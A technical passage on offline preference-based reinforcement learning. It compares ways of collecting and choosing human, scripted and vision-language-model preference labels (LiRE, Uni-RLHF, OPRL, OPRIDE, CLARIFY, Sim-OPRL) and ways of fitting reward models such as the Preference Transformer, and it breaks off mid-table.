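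The extra pairs follow logically from the answers, so they add no new information. They help because each segment appears in many pairs. Suppose an annotator prefers segment C to B and B to A. Training on these two pairs and the implied pair, C over A, raises C's reward twice and lowers A's twice, while the two effects on B roughly cancel. The network learns that C's reward is further from A's than from B's, which it could not learn from separate pairs of unrelated segments.

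The list covers fewer different segments, however. Seventeen separate queries can show 34, while the list shows only eight. Choi and colleagues limit each list to 100 answers and then start another. In their tests, 500 answers covered about 237 segments, instead of the 1,000 that separate queries could show, but gave more than 11 training pairs per answer.

Lists also assume *transitivity*, meaning that if C beats B and B beats A, then C beats A. Real judgements sometimes break this rule, and one wrong answer can make several pairs wrong. Suppose the list holds seven segments and the new one is better than all of them, but the annotator wrongly ranks it below the fourth. Even if the remaining answers are correct, the new segment will end up below the top four, and four of the derived pairs will be wrong. In a separate query, the same mistake would make only one pair wrong.

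LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula with the summed rewards themselves:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

The network's output for each step has to be positive for this to work, so the method uses $1 + \tanh(f)$, where $f$ is the raw output. A 73% preference means that two segments' sums differ by 1.0 under the Bradley–Terry model, but that one sum is 2.7 times the other under this *linear score function*. If each of four segments beats the one below it 73% of the time, their Bradley–Terry rewards could be 1, 2, 3 and 4, while their linear rewards could be 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20. The linear version spreads out the best segments, which may help the policy distinguish excellent behaviour from good behaviour.

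### How much the lists help

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, using a dataset they had built so that policies would do badly without a good reward. The labels came from a *scripted teacher*, a program that compares segments by the simulator's true reward. With 500 labels, policies trained with LiRE succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with 40% for separate pairs with the Bradley–Terry model. Policies trained on the true reward succeeded 86% of the time. Doubling the labels raised LiRE to 83% but separate pairs only to 44%. In a sweeping task with 1,000 labels, however, LiRE reached 76% and separate pairs 91%.

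The main comparison changes the lists and the score function at the same time. Results for three of the tasks (closing a box, turning a dial and pulling a lever) allow a fairer estimate. The table gives average success rates with 500 labels.

| | Bradley–Terry score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 37% | 53% |
| Ranked lists | 49% | 75% |

Lists add 12 points with one score function and 22 with the other. The linear score adds at least as much and requires no extra annotation, so it is worth trying even on comparisons a laboratory has already collected.

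The researchers also flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. LiRE lost less performance than separate pairs with the same linear score, and in the lever task it did better with 30% noise than separate pairs did with none. The spread of errors therefore seems to matter less than the worked example suggests, probably because each segment also appears in many correct pairs. However, random flips are a mild test, because an annotator who always prefers fast movements makes the same mistake throughout the list, and the other pairs will not correct it.

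In a test with human labels, one of the researchers gave 200 answers for each method in a button-pressing task. With the linear score, policies trained using LiRE succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 43% for policies trained using separate pairs. The gap is large, but it comes from one task and one annotator, who knew the research.

Lists are slower to collect with a team because each question depends on the previous answer, a limitation that Choi and colleagues acknowledge. Since each list is capped at 100 answers, five people might get around this by each building one list at the same time.

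### Labels from paid non-experts

Most studies of offline preference learning use scripted teachers because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Yuan and colleagues built Uni-RLHF, a web platform, to make human labels easier to collect and share. It picks segments from a dataset, shows them to annotators and stores the answers in a standard format. Annotators can compare segments, rate them, judge their attributes, mark key moments or draw boxes around important objects.

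The team paid about 100 people aged 18 to 45, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, and collected labels for 30 tasks. Many tasks have 2,000 comparisons of four-second clips. An annotator would need more than two hours to watch all 2,000, even with both clips playing side by side.

Before the main work began, annotators received a written task description and five examples, each with an expert's analysis. The team also included pairs that experts had already judged, filtered out labels from annotators who fell below an accuracy threshold, and improved the instructions as problems appeared. In a test on turning left at a junction, the examples and the filter each improved accuracy, and the full process reached 98% agreement with the experts. This driving task has unusually clear rules about collisions, finishing and speed, so 98% is probably close to the best one can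 expect.

Yuan and colleagues then trained policies on the crowd's labels and on scripted ones. The table gives average scores for one offline RL algorithm. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert, except for driving.

| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking, hopping and running | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
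| Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving (success rate) | 70% | 63% | 71% |

The crowd nearly matched the script, even though the scores in the first three rows favour the script because they measure the same benchmark reward that it uses to produce its labels. In driving, where success is defined separately from that reward, the crowd did better. Its labels led to 70% success in the left turn, compared with 53% for a hand-designed reward with eight components. In one example, the policy trained on the hand-designed reward hit a slow car ahead, while the policy trained on human labels waited behind it.

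These results depend heavily on the rest of the system. With another offline RL algorithm, agents trained on crowd labels scored 52 on the walking, hopping and running tasks, while agents trained on scripted labels scored 75. When the researchers also changed the type of reward network, crowd labels led to the higher score, 72 compared with 63. Crowd labels also gave the higher average in all five Atari games tested, but in three of them the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

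### Where people and scripts disagree

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, put the same queries to people and to a scripted teacher. They found that the two often disagreed in every task, and concluded that testing only with scripted teachers can give misleading results.

The script adds up the benchmark's reward over each clip and chooses the clip with the higher total. In the maze task, a total based on distance can fail to reflect which way the robot is going. Suppose one robot starts 3 metres from the goal and walks away to 4 metres, while another starts at 6 metres and approaches to 5. The first gets the higher total because it is closer at every step. A person sees that the first robot is heading the wrong way and chooses the second. In one of the real queries, the robot nearer the goal had flipped onto its back. In another, a walking robot was falling over,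 but the fall did not affect the script's choice because the benchmark's reward did not reflect it.

Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions. Kim and colleagues told the annotators to mark down a robot that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was the closer one. A script with the same rules would agree with people more often. But preference learning is supposed to avoid the work of writing such rules as code, which requires somebody to think of every case in advance.

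The source of the labels also affected how the methods compared. On four walking and hopping datasets, an ordinary reward model and the researchers' own model, which takes earlier steps into account, both scored 80 with scripted labels. With human labels, the ordinary model fell to 62 and theirs rose to 84.

A single set of human labels is not enough to rank two methods either. On one of these hopping datasets, labels from Kim's group led to a score of 12 with the ordinary model and 85 with the history-based one. Yuan's group had its own crowd label the same dataset, and got 87 with a similar ordinary model and 23 with a similar history-based one. Yuan's group also used longer clips and more labels, so the difference in annotators may not be the cause.

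Kim and colleagues labelled all the queries themselves, with 100 to 1,000 per dataset. They report that this took at most ten minutes for most datasets and one to two hours for the others. An hour or two for 1,000 queries is 4 to 7 seconds each, similar to the pace in the 2017 experiments. Ten minutes for 500 queries would be 1.2 seconds each, less than the three seconds a clip lasts, so the shorter times are probably rough estimates.

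### Vision-language models as annotators

A *vision-language model* takes images and text and answers in text, so it can compare two clips if someone describes the task. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini to label pairs of stored segments from four simulated robot-arm tasks. Gemini received the first, middle and last frames of each segment. It described and compared the two sequences, and a second prompt turned its analysis into a label. Collecting 10,000 labels per task took about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds per label, which is about as fast as a person but doesn't require anyone to watch the clips.

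Gemini's labels were correct for 69% to 81% of pairs, depending on the task. The team trained policies directly on the labels, without a reward model, and these succeeded 70% of the time on average. Perfect labels gave 78%, and imitating all the recordings gave 52%. In the plate-sliding task, Gemini's labels did as well as perfect ones, but in the sweeping task they lowered success from 84% to 66%. Gemini labeled 36% of the plate-sliding pairs as ties, which may have kept many of its least accurate labels out of the training data.

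Cheap labels can be useful despite many errors if there are enough of them. If an annotator is right 70% of the time and errs at random, correct answers exceed wrong ones by 40 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect annotator. Averaging out the noise then takes about $1/0.4^2 \approx 6$ times as many labels. By this rough estimate, 10,000 of Gemini's labels are worth about 1,600 perfect ones. This only holds for random errors. If a model consistently mistakes a gripper hovering in front of a drawer handle for one holding it, more labels will just repeat the error.

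Other measurements come from studies where the agent was still gathering experience, but they are also relevant to labelling stored experience. In *VLM-AR3L* (2026), Gemini-2.0-Flash chose the better of two images more than 70% of the time in every task, compared with 50% for guessing, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano did noticeably worse in most tasks. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) compares a model's choices with those of ten people who knew the racing game. Given video and numerical data on the cars' movements, the model agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with each other. With video alone, agreement dropped significantly. Stored robot data usually includes sensor readings, so it makes sense to add them to the prompt. All these models are old, and newer ones may do much better.

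Models can also give ratings. *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes using a model to score every stored action from 0 to 10 for its contribution to the goal, so no separate reward model is needed. But general models can estimate absolute progress poorly. In Liang and colleagues' ordering test, GPT-5 mini scored 0.19 when it estimated progress from shuffled frames, compared with 0.64 for their trained model. *VLP* (2025) also trains a model, but to label comparisons between pairs of videos for a given instruction.

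A video model can also extend a few existing labels to many more pairs. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with 10 labelled pairs per task and drew 10,000 to 50,000 further pairs from the stored data. The model turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar clips have similar numbers. An algorithm called *optimal transport* then matches labelled clips to unlabelled ones so that the total distance between matched clips is as small as possible.

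Suppose we have one labelled pair, a winner and a loser, and two new clips, A and B. The algorithm spreads a total weight of 1 over the four possible matches, giving 0.4 each to winner–A and loser–B, and 0.1 each to winner–B and loser–A. The evidence that A is better is $0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.15$. A perfect match would give 0.25, so the confidence is $0.15/0.25 = 0.6$. The method keeps labels above a set confidence and discards the rest. It outperformed earlier methods when labels were scarce, although scripts supplied the original labels in the simulated tests. It can fail when clips look alike but differ in quality. For example, a firm grasp and a loose one may have nearly the same numbers, so the method would treat them alike.

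### Collecting labels in practice

Good instructions put the rules in order of priority. For walking, Yuan's annotators first checked whether each robot was walking normally. If only one was, they chose it, even if the other had gone further. If both were, they chose the one that had gone further. If neither was, they chose the one that had kept a normal posture for longer or gone further. They could call a tie only if these rules did not decide. For the Atari games, they also had to play for at least ten minutes before annotating. Detailed rules make annotators more consistent, but they also determine much of what the reward model learns. High agreement will hide a wrong rule, so it is worth asking a few people to judge some pairs without the rules.

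Annotators should have a tie option but use it sparingly. In the Gemini experiments, leaving ties out of training raised success in all four tasks, by 1 to 5 points. LiRE needs ties to build its groups, but when Choi and colleagues doubled the difference in reward that counted as a tie, its lists lost their advantage in one task. It also helps to separate "equally good" from "cannot tell", because only the first is evidence that the two rewards should match.

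Repeating some queries measures annotator noise with little extra labelling. If an annotator errs at random 10% of the time, two answers to the same pair will agree $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time, so the error rate is lower than the disagreement rate. The repeats should swap the left and right clips, since people and models can both favour one position. Repeating every query is less useful. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 90% of the time, but by the calculation used for Gemini, single answers on three different pairs carry about 1.7 times as much information as one majority vote.

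As with reward sketches, different people's orderings are easier to pool than their numbers. But pooling does not help when people want different things. If half the annotators prefer a fast robot and half a careful one, the labels cancel out and the reward model learns that speed doesn't matter, even though it matters to every annotator. Recording who gave each answer makes such splits visible. The laboratory can then choose a rule for resolving them, train separate reward models, or ask about speed and care separately.

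## Choosing which stored segments to label

Annotators see only a tiny part of the stored data, whatever form their judgements take. Cutting a million recorded steps into 50-step clips gives 20,000 clips and about 200 million possible pairs. People may judge only ten of those pairs, or a few hundred. Because there are no new rollouts, every query has to come from this fixed collection.

The simplest method is to draw pairs at random. It needs no computation, and several people can label at once because the whole list of pairs exists in advance. However, if most of the stored behaviour is useless, most of the comparisons will be too. In one set of simulated stores described below, only 50 of 1,000 trajectories come from a reasonably competent script, and the rest consist mostly of random actions. Ten random pairs would include, on average, about one pair with a clip from those 50, and more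 than a third of the time they would include none.

### Asking where the reward models disagree

Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), the method of Shin and colleagues, looks for pairs of segments whose winner the reward model cannot yet predict. It trains an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn from the same labels but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree where the labels determine the answer and to differ elsewhere.

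An annotator first labels a few random pairs of clips, and the program trains seven reward models on the labels. It then draws many candidate pairs from the store and uses each model to predict which clip the annotator would prefer. If a fraction $p$ of the models picks the first clip, the pair's *disagreement* score is $p(1-p)$. The annotator labels the pair with the highest score, the program retrains the models with the new label included, and the cycle repeats.

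If four models pick the first clip and three pick the second, the score is $4/7 \times 3/7 \approx 0.245$. A 6–1 split scores 0.122 and a unanimous vote scores 0, so the annotator sees the 4–3 pair first. Christiano and colleagues used the same score in 2017, but on clips from new rollouts.

Counting votes ignores how confident each model is. Shin and colleagues therefore also tried *information gain*, which estimates how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the reward:

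$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to the first clip winning, $\bar{p}$ is the average over the $M$ models, and $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty prediction and 0 for a certain one. Suppose that for one pair of clips, four models give the first clip a 95% chance and three give it 5%. The average is 56%, with an entropy of 0.99 bits, while each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.70 bits. If the predictions for a second pair are 55% and 45%, each has almost as much entropy as their average, and the gain is less than 0.01 bits. Both pairs split the models 4–3 and get the top disagreement score, although the second is probably a near-tie.

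### What OPRL's tests showed

The researchers tested these rules on five simulated tasks, chosen because agents trained with a constant reward did badly on them. A scripted teacher supplied the labels. In the mazes, it labelled five random pairs and then one chosen pair per round. For a running robot, it labelled 50 random pairs and then ten chosen pairs per round. The offline RL algorithm was advantage-weighted regression, a form of weighted imitation.

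The team also tried *dropout*, which takes less computation than using seven networks. It runs a single network many times, each time with a different random part of the last layer switched off. In the table, a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
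|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze (Maze2D-Umaze) | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Choosing segments by ensemble disagreement did better than random choice on four tasks and worse on the traffic task. The paper's discussion says it did better on all five, but the paper's own figures contradict this. Dropout did worse than random choice in nine of its ten results, so choosing segments with a poor estimate of uncertainty can be worse than choosing them at random.

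The lead rests on only three runs and is fragile. When the team recomputed the averages so that the best and worst runs counted for less, the gap in the medium maze shrank from 15 points to 1. The results also depended on the offline RL algorithm. With Conservative Q-Learning, the pessimistic method described earlier, disagreement scored lower than random choice in both the small maze (55 versus 87) and the medium maze (33 versus 41), while information gain scored 100 and 115, respectively.

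A more accurate reward model sometimes led to a worse policy. After ten rounds in the traffic task, the model trained on disagreement queries predicted 88% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 84% for random queries, but its policy did worse. In the medium maze, dropout disagreement raised accuracy from 69% to 80% but lowered the policy's score from 72 to 53.

Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which six people each compared 100 random pairs from the medium maze. Retraining the ensemble between answers would have taken too long, so the program picked its 15 training labels afterwards from the answers already collected. With all six people's answers pooled, 15 labels chosen by disagreement led to a score of 122.6, against 134.6 with the true reward. Fifteen human judgements therefore recovered most of the performance, but the study is not evidence that choosing them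 by disagreement helps. Fifteen random answers from the same pool scored 122.5, and when each person's answers were used separately, random choice was slightly ahead, at 119.8 to 117.3. The researchers suggest that active choice needs a larger pool to search, which is plausible.

### Asking what would change the policy

Yang and colleagues have an explanation for why better reward models can fail to produce better policies. Choosing segments by ensemble disagreement selects for uncertainty about the reward anywhere in the store, including places that no good policy would visit. In their example, two actions lead to a dead end and have uncertain rewards between −1 and 1, while two others have a known reward of zero and lead to a state with a high return, say 10. The ensemble will disagree most about the first two actions, so the annotator will compare those, but the agent should avoid both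 whichever the annotator prefers.

Their method, OPRIDE, measures disagreement about value instead. It trains two reward models on different random samples of the labels, then uses offline RL to train a value function for each. The next query is the pair of stored trajectories $\tau_1, \tau_2$ that maximises

$$\left|\,\bigl(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\bigr) - \bigl(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\bigr)\,\right|$$

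where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the two value functions. In the example, both functions value the starting state at about 10, because both assume that the agent will choose one of the good actions. The doubt about the dead end drops out.

The double difference matters because a comparison reveals only which trajectory is better. Suppose the first function values trajectories A and B at 8 and 5, and the second values them at 4 and 7. The first puts A ahead by 3 and the second puts B ahead by 3, so the score is 6, and the annotator's answer will be evidence against one of the functions. For trajectories C and D, the first function gives values of 12 and 10, and the second gives 6 and 4. The functions assign very different values to each trajectory, but both put C ahead by 2, so the score is 0 and the annotator labels a different pair.

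The rule can score a pair highly even when both functions predict the same answer. If one function puts E ahead of F by 9 and the other by 1, the score is 8, which is higher than the score for A and B.

The rule is based on the set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. Any two of these functions can give different values for how much better one policy is than another, and the largest such difference is the set's *diameter*. Once the diameter is small, all the remaining functions rank the policies in nearly the same way, even if they still assign different rewards in some part of the stored data. Choosing a query with a high score is meant to reduce the diameter as fast as possible.

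Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one, for an idealised version of the method. Without its constants, logarithms and discount factors, it is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{C^{\dagger}}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{K}} + \sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the store, $K$ the number of queries and $d$ a measure of how complicated the reward can be. The first term is the usual error of offline RL, with $C^{\dagger}$ measuring coverage. The second shrinks as people answer more queries. The third appears only because the annotator judges replayed trajectories instead of new ones from the candidate policies. Its $C$ is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the data does. More labels do nothing to the third term. If $C$ rises from 1 to 100, keeping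 the term the same size takes 100 times as much data.

### Ten queries per task

The main tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with the same stores of 1,000 mostly random trajectories. Each method had ten queries per task. Over ten tasks and five training runs, OPRIDE averaged 65, compared with 30 for OPRL. Information Directed Reward Learning, a 2021 method that also seeks information about the best policy, averaged 57. OPRIDE's much smaller lead over this method suggests that most of its gain over OPRL comes from seeking information about the best policy, and less from its particular formula.

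OPRIDE also changes policy training by lowering the discount where values are uncertain. An ablation on seven tasks kept that change fixed and varied only how the queries were chosen. The average score was 58 with random pairs, 57 with disagreement and 83 with OPRIDE's rule. Much of the gain came from two tasks. Compared with random pairs, OPRIDE's rule raised the score from 14 to 79 on peg insertion and from 29 to 79 on sweeping. Over the other five tasks, it raised the average from 73 to 85. The paper's table comparing reward differences with value differences repeats figures from this ablation, so it adds no further evidence.

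Disagreement may need more starting labels than it had in the comparison with OPRL, where the seven-model ensemble started from a single random pair. Shin and colleagues started from 5 or 50 pairs, and found that even 25 were too few for the running robot's ensemble to estimate its uncertainty well. Starting with 100 also reduced the benefit of using disagreement, because labels on random pairs had already produced a good reward model by then.

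OPRIDE's gains also level off quickly. In the hammering task, it scored 50 with 10 queries, 76 with 20, 79 with 30 and 80 with 100. In a test on five Atari games, 15 people each compared 50 pairs per game, and OPRIDE scored highest in all five. In Breakout it scored 257, against 154 for the 2021 method and 126 for OPRL. That test compared whole systems, so the discount change may account for part of the difference.

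### Avoiding pairs that people cannot judge

Choosing pairs by model disagreement can produce queries that a person can't answer. Models often disagree about two clips because the clips are almost equally good, and an annotator can't tell them apart either. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using a scripted teacher that skips a pair when the true rewards are close. On four tasks, the teacher could answer 43% of the queries from an ordinary reward model without active selection, but only 21% of those chosen by disagreement. In the hammering task, it skipped 87% of the queries chosen by disagreement.

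Their method also learns from pairs the annotator skipped. A network turns each clip into a short list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Training moves two clips' embeddings apart if the annotator could choose between them and together if the annotator skipped the pair. On its own, this tends to overfit a small set of labels, and it doesn't use which clip the annotator preferred. A second loss takes two answered pairs at a time and moves the embeddings of the two preferred clips closer together, then does the same for the two rejected clips. Any two answered pairs can form a training example, so 100 answers provide 4,950 examples.

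The distance between two embeddings then predicts whether a person can judge the pair. The program groups distances into intervals and compares the share of clear pairs with the share of skipped pairs in each. Suppose annotators could judge 30% of close pairs, 55% of medium-distance pairs and 80% of distant pairs. The method's formula would then make a distant pair about 20 times as likely to be kept as a close one, and about four times as likely as a medium-distance one. From the remaining pairs, the program picks those with the highest disagreement.

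This raised the share of answerable queries to 64% on the same four tasks. It also produced better policies than OPRL on all nine tasks tested with the standard skipping rule, with success rising from 57% to 78% for turning a dial and from 61% to 68% for sweeping. Taking only the clearest pairs, however, lowered success to 61% and 49%, probably because the chosen pairs were too similar. The reward model can also often already predict the answer to an easy query.

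Choosing queries by disagreement has value despite the wasted queries. OPRL got fewer usable answers than the ordinary reward model but produced better policies on all nine tasks, so the answers it did get must have been useful. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper reports two scores for the ordinary model on the dial-turning task with 1,000 queries, 14% in one table and 57% in another.

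Mu and colleagues also labelled clips of a walking robot themselves, with 100 queries per run. They could judge 63% of the pairs chosen by their method, CLARIFY, and 53% of those chosen by OPRL, which selects pairs by disagreement. With the scripted teacher, the figures were 47% and 16%, so it probably exaggerated how hard the pairs are to judge. The methods differed more in label accuracy, with answers matching the true reward 87% of the time on CLARIFY's pairs and 67% on OPRL's. The average return was 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with OPRL.

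### Asking about behaviour that nobody recorded

All these methods fail if the store doesn't contain the comparison that matters. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by asking the annotator to compare simulated trajectories. They generate these with a *transition model*, which is trained on the store to predict the next state from the current state and action.

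Sim-OPRL keeps five transition models and five reward models. For each reward model, it finds the policy that would do best in simulation, with a penalty wherever the transition models disagree about what happens next. The penalty makes the method pessimistic about uncertain transitions, so it avoids them. It is optimistic about uncertain rewards and investigates them by generating ten trajectories from each policy and picking the pair, from two different policies, on which the reward models disagree most. The annotator therefore compares trajectories from plausible candidates for the final policy.

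A toy problem with five states shows the benefit most clearly. Every stored trajectory passes through the same bad state, so comparing two of them reveals little about how bad it is. The simulation can join recorded moves into a route that avoids the bad state, and the annotator can compare that route with one that passes through the bad state. The table gives the number of labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible policy on a 100-point scale.

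| Task | Random stored pairs | Stored pairs with most disagreement | Simulated pairs | Real rollouts (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid with obstacles | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Treating sepsis | Not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The last column shows the disadvantage of working offline. An online learner can visit states where its transition model is wrong and correct the model, which is why it needed only a third as many labels for sepsis. The values in the disagreement column may be a little too high, because the researchers searched only 45 candidate pairs for each query to save time.

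Model error enters this method twice. The annotator may give a correct judgement of something that could never happen, such as a patient recovering at an impossible speed. The final policy also trains inside the same simulation, so it inherits the errors even if the reward is perfect. If $\epsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall and $\epsilon_T$ is the part due to the transition model, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to

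$$\frac{1}{(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2}$$

With a target of 20 points, a model error of 5 leaves a margin of 15, while an error of 15 leaves a margin of 5 and requires nine times as many labels. Once the model error reaches 20, the analysis no longer guarantees success with any number of labels. Removing the penalty on uncertain transitions also hurt performance in the toy problem, because annotators were then asked about unreliable trajectories.

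A program supplied all the labels in these experiments, so no person had to interpret a simulated trajectory. A person could probably do so for sepsis, where the simulator's state is a short list of vital signs and treatments. For a robot arm filmed by six cameras, the transition model would have to produce video good enough to show whether a grasp is firm. Pace and colleagues also mention an advantage of simulated patients in medicine: the experts do not need access to real records.

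### When choosing is worth the trouble

Actively choosing which segments to label reduces the number of labels needed, but it takes computing time and makes people wait. OPRIDE retrains its value functions after every answer, and the training before the tenth query takes 100,000 steps. Asking for several labels per round reduces the waiting, though the highest-scoring pairs in a round may be nearly identical. The labels are also suited to the model used to select the segments, so they may be less useful if a laboratory later changes its reward network.

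Whether the saving matters depends mainly on how long each judgement takes. With the running robot, choosing pairs by disagreement saved 37 of 108 labels. At five seconds each, that is about three minutes, so labelling more random pairs would be easier. In the sepsis task, simulated queries saved 417 labels. If a doctor needed one minute to compare two courses of treatment, this would save about seven hours.

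The benefit of choosing pairs by disagreement also depends on the quality of the stored data. When Pace and colleagues replaced the running robot's random data with a mixture of average and expert runs, choosing pairs at random took 47 labels and choosing them by disagreement took 45. With only 30 labels, however, disagreement scored 72 points and random choice scored 57. Choosing queries carefully helps most when good behaviour is rare in the store and a few dozen labels are available.

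A fixed random batch is usually enough when a laboratory can collect several hundred short comparisons, when many people label at once, or when a vision-language model supplies thousands of cheap labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) suggests that simple baselines can also be surprisingly competitive for language models that already have strong prior knowledge.

For budgets in between, a sensible compromise is to label a random batch first, train the ensemble, and then label one or two rounds of chosen pairs with a "cannot tell" option. Some of the random pairs should be held out as a test set. Chosen pairs are unusual by design, so a reward model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest of the stored data.

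## Fitting a reward model to the judgements

The default reward model is a small network. The version that Kim and colleagues used as a baseline passes the state and action through two hidden layers of 256 units each and outputs a single number, the reward. This reward is *Markovian*, which means that it depends only on the current state and action. For a simulated hopping robot, whose state and action together make 14 numbers, the network has about 70,000 adjustable parameters. Kim's group fitted it to between 100 and 500 labels, so many different reward functions could fit the labels equally well.

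### One label for a hundred steps

Each of those labels compares two segments of 100 steps without showing which steps earned the judgement. Identifying those steps is called *credit assignment*. Suppose a robot arm closes a box in one segment and misses the lid in the other. The network could give the moment of closing a reward of 5 and every other step in both segments 0. It could also give every step of the good segment 0.05 more than every step of the bad one. Either way, the sums are 5 apart, the predicted probability of the label is 0.993, and the loss is the same.

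In practice the fitted rewards tend to look like the second solution. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the default model's rewards along segments of a box-closing task and found them almost flat. In a task of pulling out a plug, more than 40% of the steps had a true reward below 0.05 on a normalised scale, while the model gave most steps a reward between 0.4 and 0.5. They attribute this to the loss, which they say stops widening the gap between two segments' total rewards once the better segment has the higher total. This slightly overstates the effect, because the gradient shrinks gradually, but at a gap of 5 it is less than 1% of its maximum.

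An ideal RL algorithm will find the right policy from a flat reward if the small differences are in the right places. But value functions learned from a fixed store contain errors, and these can easily outweigh a difference of 0.05 between a good step and a bad one.

Kim and colleagues object to two assumptions in the usual model. One is that the reward is Markovian, although an annotator watches a clip from start to finish and judges later events in the light of earlier ones. The other is that all steps count equally, although people's judgements often depend on a few striking moments. (Other researchers doubt that people compare summed rewards at all, and suggest that they compare how far each choice fell short of the best one.)

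### Inside the Preference Transformer

Kim's group replaced the small network with a *transformer*, the type of network behind language models. Its main operation is *attention*, in which each position in a sequence draws information from other positions in proportions the network computes. The group's Preference Transformer processes a segment in four steps.

1. It turns the 100 states and 100 actions into 200 vectors, each marked with its time step.
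2. A *causal* transformer processes the vectors. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the output $x_t$ summarises the segment up to step $t$.
3. A second layer, the preference attention layer, computes three things from each $x_t$: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a single number $\hat r_t$, which is the reward. Since $x_t$ contains nothing about later steps, the reward depends only on the past and present.
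4. The layer compares every query with every key, including later ones, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. The *importance weight* $w_t$ is the average share that step $t$ receives, and it depends on the whole segment.

For a segment of $H$ steps,

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{q_i \cdot k_{t'}}}$$

and the weighted sum takes the place of the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula:

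$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t} w_t\, \hat r_t$$

Under equal weights, a three-step segment with rewards (1, −2, 1) ties with one whose rewards are (0, 0, 0). If the middle step of the first segment is a stumble and the weights are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the first segment's weighted sum is $0.2 - 1.2 + 0.2 = -0.8$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers it to the second is $1/(1+e^{0.8}) \approx 0.31$.

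### What relabelling loses

To relabel the store, the program gives the network the 100 transitions ending at step $t$ and keeps $\hat r_t$ as the reward for that step. It discards the weights because a step's weight depends on the clip it appears in, and would be different if the clip began a second later.

In the example, the store now holds the rewards 1, −2 and 1. Without discounting, they add up to zero, so RL treats the stumble as no worse than the uneventful segment, even though the network had learned that people dislike it. How often this happens depends on how the network splits each step's contribution between reward and weight. A contribution of −1.2 can come from a reward of −2 with a weight of 0.6, or from a reward of −3.6 with a weight of one third. Both fit the labels equally well, but the second keeps its full effect when the weights are dropped. The network's accuracy at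 predicting labels therefore measures the quality of the weighted sum, which RL doesn't use.

The reward's dependence on history causes a separate problem, because the policy and value function in Kim's main experiments receive the current state but not the history. Suppose a pose earns 0.8 after steady walking and 0.2 after a stumble, and both histories are equally common in the store. The value function has the same input in both cases, so it learns as if the reward were 0.5. The history helps only to the extent that the current state reflects it.

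Some tasks do need a memory. In online training, Kim's group used 300 queries to teach a simulated hopping robot to do double backflips. The reward for this task has to reflect the number of rotations so far, and an agent with a Markovian reward failed to learn it. In the offline setting, the researchers also tried giving the policy some history by adding the previous step's predicted reward to the state, but the average score fell from 49 to 38 in the mazes and from 84 to 77 in walking and hopping. They suspect that the RL algorithm's settings, tuned for ordinary states, did not suit the expanded ones. The added reward is also a single number, which carries little information about the past.

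### The original results and the reruns

Kim and colleagues tested their model with human labels on three groups of four datasets. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot moves through a maze. The table gives averages over eight training runs. It includes a model based on an LSTM, an older type of network with a memory. This model uses information from earlier steps but weights all steps equally.

| Tasks | Task's own reward | Markovian model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
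|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
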